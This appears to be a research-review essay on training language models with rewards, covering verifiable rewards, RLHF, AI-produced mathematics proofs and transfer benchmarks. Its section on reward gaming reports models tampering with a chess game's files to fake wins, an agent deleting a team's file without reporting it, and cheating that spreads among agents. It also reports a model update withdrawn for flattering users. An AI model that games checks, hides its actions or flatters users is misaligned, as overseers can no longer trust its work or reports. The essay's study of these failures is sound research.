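Another approach is to make prediction itself the source of reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short chain of reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is

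r = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where c is the reasoning, xₜ the token that really came next, and p̄ the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model that did no reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it makes the prediction worse, the reward is negative. Nobody has to supply an answer key, so any text will do.

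They tried this on a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After all the models received the same further training, the one with early reasoning still led the one with ordinary pretraining, by 42.5% to 39.9%. On these figures, the lead halved from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound.

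A model with 12 billion parameters gained more, rising from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a loop in which reward keeps refining a generative model. But the reward still comes from predicting human text, so it favours reasoning that helps the model predict what people wrote.

### Should reward come first?

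*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more radical change of using reward during pretraining. It argues that learning to predict text gives a model poor habits of reasoning that later reinforcement learning cannot undo. A model that sees "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Most text also leaves out the reasoning that led to its conclusions.

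Han and colleagues' main analogy is the game of Go. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human players and then improved it with reinforcement learning. AlphaZero used reinforcement learning alone and became stronger than AlphaGo. Han and colleagues compared the two methods on a smaller board and report that starting with human games restricted what the program later explored.

They also tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples included in the question. In one language, which has only eight commands, OpenAI's o1 wrote programs to print two-letter words with 71% accuracy after seeing one example. None of the five other models, which lacked o1's extensive reward training for reasoning, scored above 3%. But o1 scored only 1% when sorting five items. In the other language, it was no better than several of the other models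 at printing words, and it failed completely at calculating factorials and Fibonacci numbers. The results suggest reward training may help a model use unfamiliar rules, though o1 could have differed from the other models in many other ways.

The analogy with Go is weak mainly because a language model that writes at random would almost never earn a reward, as Byrnes's figures for proofs illustrated. A Go program that plays at random against itself still finishes its games, and one side always wins, so it gets a useful reward from the start. Han and colleagues agree that learning language this way from scratch is infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then gradually adding more tokens until the model can apply its reasoning to ordinary language. They would also keep the model's knowledge in a separate memory, so that it could reason about new material without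 relying on old associations.

The proposal is worth testing. The evidence shows that pretraining on human examples can limit later learning in a small game, and that the language models of 2024 handled unfamiliar rules badly. But it does not support the word "requires" in the title, and the Navier–Stokes proof showed that a model that starts from human text can go beyond what people already know.

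### Sutton on discovery

Sutton objects to the output of generative models as well as to the order of their training. He opens *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech he recorded in 2026 for a meeting about AI in science and mathematics, with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both good and novel, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He says this applies exactly to generative AI, because the quality of its output comes from the examples it learned from and the novelty comes from chance.

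Sutton describes discovery as producing varied possibilities, evaluating them and keeping the best. Evolution, science and reinforcement learning all work this way. A model that has only learned from examples can produce variety but cannot evaluate it. If a user asks for ten pictures and picks one, the user has done the evaluating. Sutton again argues that prediction, even with a world model, is not enough without a goal.

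The claim that such output is never both good and novel is too strong. Pretraining in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment covered at most about 13 million of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible lists of 50 numbers. When the pretrained model wrote out a long answer to a new list, the answer was almost certainly new and correct. Sutton could fairly say that the model was applying a known method and had discovered nothing, but his own list of systems capable of discovery includes AlphaFold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly on protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and it accurately predicted the structures of many other proteins. Learning from examples can evidently produce new knowledge if the examples follow a pattern that extends to new cases.

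Sutton's objection is stronger when nobody has an example of the kind of answer needed, but even then it applies to few of the models people now use. He says that some language models have been augmented and are no longer purely generative, and he counts the programming assistant Claude Code among the systems that can discover things. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* says that language models with search, automatic checks or reinforcement learning can become part of a system that makes discoveries. It describes how far this will work outside games, programming and other tasks with clear tests as an open question.

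Reward training for a language model includes all of Sutton's steps: the model makes several attempts, a check evaluates them, and the update makes the successful ones more probable. Pretraining makes the attempts well informed, which Sutton allows, since good scientists don't choose their theories at random either. On this view, the falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' table reflects a loss of variety. As training reinforced what worked, the model gradually stopped producing the unusual attempts that might have led to something new.

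Sutton describes a similar problem inside neural networks. Their parameters start out random, but nothing renews that variety, and over time the networks tend to lose their ability to learn. To counter this, his group periodically resets some of the less used neurons to small random values. Variety in parameters is different from variety in a language model's answers, and it is not clear that the resets would also preserve the latter.

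Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people. Models without training in reasoning kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. We would expect the opposite if reward training always narrowed a model's output, although the two kinds of model may differ in other ways. No model spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily.

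Language models were also weak at judging the ideas, agreeing only loosely with the experts. A model that Evans trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But it had learned to predict scientists' opinions of an idea, and only an experiment could show whether those opinions were right.

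## Where the reward comes from

Training by reward requires a way to score the model's output. A computer can score a formal proof quickly, but Evans needed the opinions of thousands of scientists to score research ideas. If reliable scores exist for only a few kinds of work, a general system will have to learn the rest some other way.

### Proofs and programs

Verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, work best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 are right takes only one multiplication.

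Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* uses the same idea for open problems, listing ones for which a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI listed the problem, but a program can check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

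Most theorems need a proof rather than an object, and developers can check proofs with a program such as Lean. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong proof almost never passes, however persuasive it sounds. The check also takes little enough compute to repeat constantly, which allowed AlphaProof to learn from so many of its own proofs.

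A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator left out "greater than 2", the model could disprove the statement with the number 2, and Lean would accept the disproof.

Software tests are weaker than proof checkers because they try only some inputs. A program that is supposed to sort any list can pass a test of five lists by storing the five answers. Tests still provide a lot of usable reward. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since a developer can measure whether a change makes a program faster or lowers a model's loss.

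Mistakes in a check do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers. If the model is right 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it is right only once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% of them are wrong, and training will mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass the check. So a judge that is good enough for routine work may be useless on problems the model can rarely solve, whereas a proof checker remains reliable there.

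### Mathematics in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026), or about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used a lot of help from AI to prove that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force, and released their proof.

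djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula.

To see how unusual the year was, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

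In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A failure rate of 91% would make a system useless for most office work, because somebody would have to find the good answers among the bad ones. When a proof checker can do the sorting, the failures only waste computation. Complete Lean certificates came with 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

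Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, although a computer can search for them by trying one candidate after another. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that proving a theorem is not the same as asking a good question. People chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes the usual method as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down, pasting it into a model with some encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. Wording the problem can also take skill. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones.

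No program can check whether a question is worth asking. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank its open problems by significance. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. A reward for finished proofs measures neither clarity nor understanding. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results yet, but expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

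On the other side, Roman Sauer calls two of the October solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Both used a trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, on two problems that he says could not be farther apart. A long proof also requires many smaller questions, because the model has to guess which intermediate statements might be true and useful. It can test a guess by seeing whether it helps to prove the theorem, so a reward for the theorem indirectly rewards good questions of this kind. It does not reward a question that opens a new field, because the value of such a question may become clear only decades later.

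Reward can improve a model a great deal when its work can be checked almost perfectly, as in mathematics, although the many published proofs in the pretraining data probably helped there too.

### Work without a checker

For most other work, developers have to approximate the judgment of a competent person. One way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

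P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's score is higher by 1, people should prefer it 73% of the time. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 in this way. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model, which had 175 billion.

People reward what pleases them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. People also can't rate a quality they have no way to judge. For example, a client knows whether a report reads well long before finding out whether its forecast was right.

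Training against an imperfect score can make a model worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in 2022 by letting one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and training policies against smaller models that had learned to imitate it. As training went on, the imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. It roughly followed

R = d(α − β log d)

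where d is the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 5 when d is about 20, and is back to zero when d is about 55. The penalty for drifting from the base model helps to stop training before this happens, but it also limits what the model can learn.

A language model can also do the grading. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek trained a judge to mark ordinary written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and added a second check that the faults it named were real. A model trained to write proofs for this judge scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition problems when given a lot of computation. Learned judges can therefore work well without a formal checker, at least in mathematics, where a careful reader can usually find the mistakes in a proof.

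Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that other judges, language models asked to compare an answer with the correct one, sometimes accepted a single colon or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. They noticed this when a model in training had begun to write little besides such responses.

Written grading criteria give the judge a narrower job. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, about ten for each conversation. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used lists of criteria as a reward, and their model scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall mark. But criteria cover only what their writers thought of. An answer can satisfy all ten and still contain a dangerous mistake that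 none of them covers, and training on those criteria would not penalize it. Writing good criteria also takes experts, so a firm that wants to train a model on a new kind of work must first pay them to describe how to do it well.

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cognitive Training for Language Models* to make the tasks from the model itself. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including texts that it would almost never write, so these probabilities contain information that its answers do not reveal. Their "cross-entropy games" compute rewards from these probabilities. In one such game, a model could write hints for a problem with a known solution and receive a larger reward the more a hint raised the probability of that solution, so no human would have to judge the hints. This resembles the reward that Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave for useful reasoning,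 but the games allow a much greater variety of tasks.

The harder part is choosing which games to play. Hongler and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, the next game should be the one with the highest value of

(qd + bp) / l

Here q measures how much learning the game improves play at earlier games, and d measures how much the game teaches that earlier games did not. The gain in scores on outside benchmarks is b, p sets the importance of those benchmarks, and l is the length of the game's code. A game that teaches almost nothing new has a d near zero, so it needs to improve the benchmark scores to be worth adding.

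This theoretical proposal assumes, without proof, that such games can approximate the learning from any other series of tasks. A game based on the probabilities the model assigns to statements will also reward its misconceptions. The benchmark term guards against this, but it depends on tasks that people have designed and can score.

Developers can avoid judges by basing rewards on measured consequences, as Silver and Sutton recommend. These rewards are harder to game but often slow to arrive. An agent rewarded for a firm's quarterly profit would get four rewards a year, and most of the variation in them would have nothing to do with its work.

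### Reward gaming

Models sometimes earn a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). The check was whether the file showed a win, so a model that could edit the file did not need to play well.

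How often models do this now varies widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

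| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact ranking is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating. Efroni points out that people and model judges both overlook some cheating, so tests like this one can undercount it.

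A low rate for single agents may not hold for groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem as agents that had seen an empty record.

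So even verifiable rewards are only as reliable as the barrier that keeps the agent from tampering with the check. Mathematics has an advantage here too, because a proof checker can run on a separate computer and needs only the proof from the agent. An office agent usually has to work with the same files and accounts that show whether it did the job.

### Can one number express every goal?

All these methods produce a reward that is a single number, or scalar. Vamplew and colleagues think this is a mistake because intelligent agents have to balance conflicting aims, such as an animal's needs for food, water and safety. Silver and his coauthors had anticipated this objection in "Reward is enough", writing that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

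Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted combinations cannot produce every sensible compromise. An agent that handles insurance claims might be able to learn three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for accuracy, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for accuracy, and the third scores 4 for both. Most firms would want the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets a total of 4 and one of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights gives the third policy the highest total.

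A different scalar reward does favor the balanced policy. If the reward at the end of each day is the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy gets 4 and the others get 0. The example therefore counts against adding up weighted scores, not against scalar rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument, which is about changing priorities. An agent that keeps separate scores can learn policies for several possible goals at once and switch when the firm decides that accuracy matters more, while an agent trained only on the total may have to be retrained. They also expect people to find it easier to write several rewards than to fit everything they care about into one.

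In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. They found that it can't express some simple tasks. Suppose an assistant has to answer two letters from a client, in English or French, and the only requirement is that both replies use the same language. Two English replies must earn more than English followed by French, so English must earn more than French in the second letter. But two French replies must earn more than French followed by English, so French must also earn more than English in the second letter. A reward that depends only on which letter is being answered and which language is chosen can't meet both conditions.

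The problem disappears if the state includes the language of the first reply. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or shows that there isn't one.

Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out general conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). Four of them are the classic axioms of expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two futures, and its comparisons must not go round in a circle. Its preference between two futures must stay the same if each is mixed with an equal chance of some third one. And no outcome can be infinitely more important than another. The fifth condition concerns time. If u is the utility of a future, and t·A means that event t happens and then future A follows, there must be a discount γ(t), never negative, such that

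u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

In other words, what happens first may shrink the difference between two later futures but cannot reverse it. Moving the terms around shows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same whatever A is. If we call this quantity r(t), then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is a reward now plus the discounted value of everything later. An agent whose preferences meet all five conditions therefore behaves as if it were maximizing a scalar reward, and one that breaks any of them does not.

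People's preferences break these conditions fairly often. A hospital that would not accept any amount of money in exchange for extra risk to a patient treats one outcome as infinitely more important than another. A parent with one treat and two children may be indifferent about which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin, which breaks the condition about mixing. The two letters break the condition about time, because the first reply reverses the preference for the second. Designers can usually get around these cases, but only if someone notices that the simple reward is wrong. A very large penalty can then stand in for an infinite one, and the state can record whether the parent tossed a coin.

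*Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) raises a practical difficulty that these theorems leave out. A young songbird has to learn its song by practising, and part of its brain already judges how good the song sounds. The bird also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. If the reward were simply higher for better singing, a bad singer would find practice unrewarding and give up. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't help a bird that improves slowly, even though that bird needs practice most.

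Songbirds evolved two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that chooses between practising and foraging gets more reward for practice when the song is bad. A single reward for raising chicks could in principle teach the bird both how to sing and when to practise, but it would come many months after the practice, and the bird would have few chances to learn from it. Several rewards can therefore make learning feasible even when one would be enough to define the goal.

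Byrnes adds that some parts of a brain should not learn from reward. He imagines a camper who hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the fright changed his whole brain to make such experiences less likely, he might avoid camping, but he might also stop opening his eyes or recognizing spiders. Perception has to learn from prediction so that it stays accurate even when what he sees is unpleasant. This supports the hypothesis, which gives prediction a separate role, but it raises a concern about language models, because reward changes the same parameters that store the model's knowledge.

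Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* mainly that the intelligence needed to write a reward comes from outside the agent. The kitchen robot in "Reward is enough" could keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. Its designers would have to add constraints, and check them again whenever the family got a new pet or had another baby. They would also have to decide how the robot should divide its time when it can't clean everything. Glukhov also argues that people don't maximize a single reward, since innovators keep going although most can expect little or no profit, and criminals persist although honest work would usually pay better. These cases show that people don't maximize money, but they don't rule out a reward that includes pride or excitement. However, a reward that can include anything is open to Roitblat's charge of vagueness.

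His point about constraints is weaker for a robot whose policy begins as a language model. The model has already learned in pretraining that families want to keep their children and pets, so designers don't have to write down every such fact. But they have to make sure that training for cleanliness doesn't override what it learned in pretraining.

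## From success on rewarded tasks to general competence

Dependable rewards exist for only some kinds of work, so it matters whether training on those kinds also improves a system at others, an effect researchers call transfer. They can measure transfer directly by training a model on one task and testing it on another. Tests of finished systems cover more of the work that people do, but they are harder to interpret because developers rarely publish what they trained on.

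### Training on one task and testing on another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on a card game and then tested it with one rule changed. The player has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 3, a 2 and a 1, one answer under the training rule is 10 × 2 + 3 + 1. Under the test rule, an player who had memorized that answer would no longer make 24, but could use 13 × 2 − 3 + 1 instead.

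The researchers also trained the model to follow directions through city streets. In training it chose compass directions such as "northwest", and in the test it had to choose turns such as "slightly right". For each task, one copy of the model learned by reward and another by imitating correct answers. The table gives each copy's success under the changed rules, counting individual steps for navigation.

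| Task | Starting model | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, from pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In every case, reward training improved performance and imitation worsened it. In navigation, the copy trained by imitation probably kept naming compass points. For a ten-step route with independent errors, raising per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% raises the chance of completing the route from 12% to 43%. But in the card game, the reward-trained copy still failed about 85% of the time, although the new rule was very close to the old one. Reward training also depended on some earlier imitation, which taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

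Mathematics is a more important case because developers have many good rewards for it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems alone. One copy earned a reward for each correct answer, and the other imitated a larger model's solutions. The researchers then tested both on other subjects.

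| Average score on four tests | Base model | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Other language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reward training on other reasoning, but its four individual scores average 51.0%.)

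Reward training raised scores by 26 points in mathematics and by an average of 9.5 points, a little over a third as much, on three of the four tests of other reasoning. The average gain across all four was 21 points, which makes the transfer look almost complete, but most of that gain comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the reward-trained copy 65.4%. Imitation training raised that score even further, so the base model may have failed mainly because it did not answer in the expected form.

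Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found the same advantage for reward training over imitation. They think reward training has this advantage because it disturbs the rest of the model so little. In their experiment, it mostly changed how often the model used words that organize an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense, because a model trained by reward learns from its own answers, while an imitating model has to adopt someone else's wording.

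*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model sometimes works at least as well as reward training. It tries to close the remaining gap between the two methods by filtering the examples used for imitation.

Transfer from solving problems to acting as an agent looks weaker. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex trained a language model on long worked solutions to difficult problems, in early experiments without examples of tool use. Yandex then gave this model and a comparable one from the Chinese Qwen series the same agent training, and the Yandex model did much worse on most agent tests. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The gap shrank substantially when Yandex added examples of tool use to pretraining, which is stronger evidence. The model also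 improved more in later reinforcement learning if it had seen such examples.

Yandex tested the final version before and after the reasoning stage. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33% to 97%. Yandex also compared the model with and without the reasoning stage after giving both the same training as agents. The one with the reasoning stage completed 54% of a set of software repairs, compared with 31% for the one without. But the difference was smaller at planning trips (21% compared with 16%) and at a shopping task (29% compared with 27%). Even these gains may not come from reasoning alone, because the data for that stage seem to have included tool use by then.

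Yandex, which generated artificial databases and office-like tasks for its agents, also found that adding new domains helped more than adding similar tasks in domains it already covered.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar games, to measure transfer in finished systems. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and a pointer, and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures. Players therefore can't use much of the knowledge that helped Dubey and colleagues' players.

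The scoring follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning. The score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. A cap slightly above 1 stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with five levels is

E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15

and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose people need 20 actions for each level. An agent takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels, 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is 4.75/15, or 32%.

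Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so an agent that matches it does better than a typical member of the public.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. An agent would average 0.5% if it efficiently finished the first level in one game out of 13 and achieved nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% in the spring. Scores rose quickly after that.

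| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's own pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the organization for the 70.3%.

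In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes after each move. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing the AGI era based on the higher score, when the same model scores 62.7% on the benchmark's own software.

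The adapted setup does not reveal how to play, although the complaint about the announcement is fair. Programs that do contain strategies have quite different effects. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. By contrast, preserving the model's reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra to a nearly perfect score across the whole set.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports the model's scores at different reasoning settings. On the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted setup, they were at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". So Astra could already work out the games, and most of its failures on the standard setup came from losing track of what it had worked out. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. The Decoder reports that the official test discarded Sol's reasoning after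 every action, and that OpenAI claimed Sol would beat Claude Opus 5 if the reasoning were kept.

The higher score is the better measure of how well these models learn a new game, because people taking the test remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower score measures a different skill that matters at work. An employee who takes over a colleague's project often has only written notes, which help only if the person who wrote them knew what to include.

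In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where the objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. When the testers let it run code, it wrote small programs that simulated the game, searched for plans and checked predictions against what happened on the screen. For one maze, it modelled the guards' patrols. A language model has no separate world model, but Astra could evidently build one when needed and use it to plan.

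The share of the progress that comes from transfer depends on what the developers trained on. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a model can generate puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on millions of the results. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests in the series. During one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the question did not mention it.

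ARC Prize tried to prevent this by publishing only 25 games and making the private ones quite different. A company could still build thousands of small games of its own. If OpenAI did so, the 100% score shows transfer from some games to others, which are much more alike than games and office work. Other results suggest that success at static puzzles, at least, does not guarantee success at games. ARC Prize reports that Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, which uses puzzles without interaction (81.7% and 83.9%), but very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games (2.6% and 72.4%), although the two models may have used different setups.

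### Longer and messier work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have exact rules and a definite end. To measure progress on longer tasks, the evaluation organization METR times skilled people on each task and has models attempt the same ones. It then estimates how a model's success falls as the tasks get longer. A simple form of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls. H is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time.

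In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of up to 16 minutes. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

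Agents do much worse on work inside AI companies than METR's longest horizon would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents finished the company's own research tasks. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. They finished 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

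If three and six hours are typical of the two ranges, the curve above gives a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of METR's longest, although the horizon still grew fast, doubling about every five months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at a success rate of 80%, where estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predict.

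Some of the difference arises because OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished without help, while METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained. The averages also combine very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

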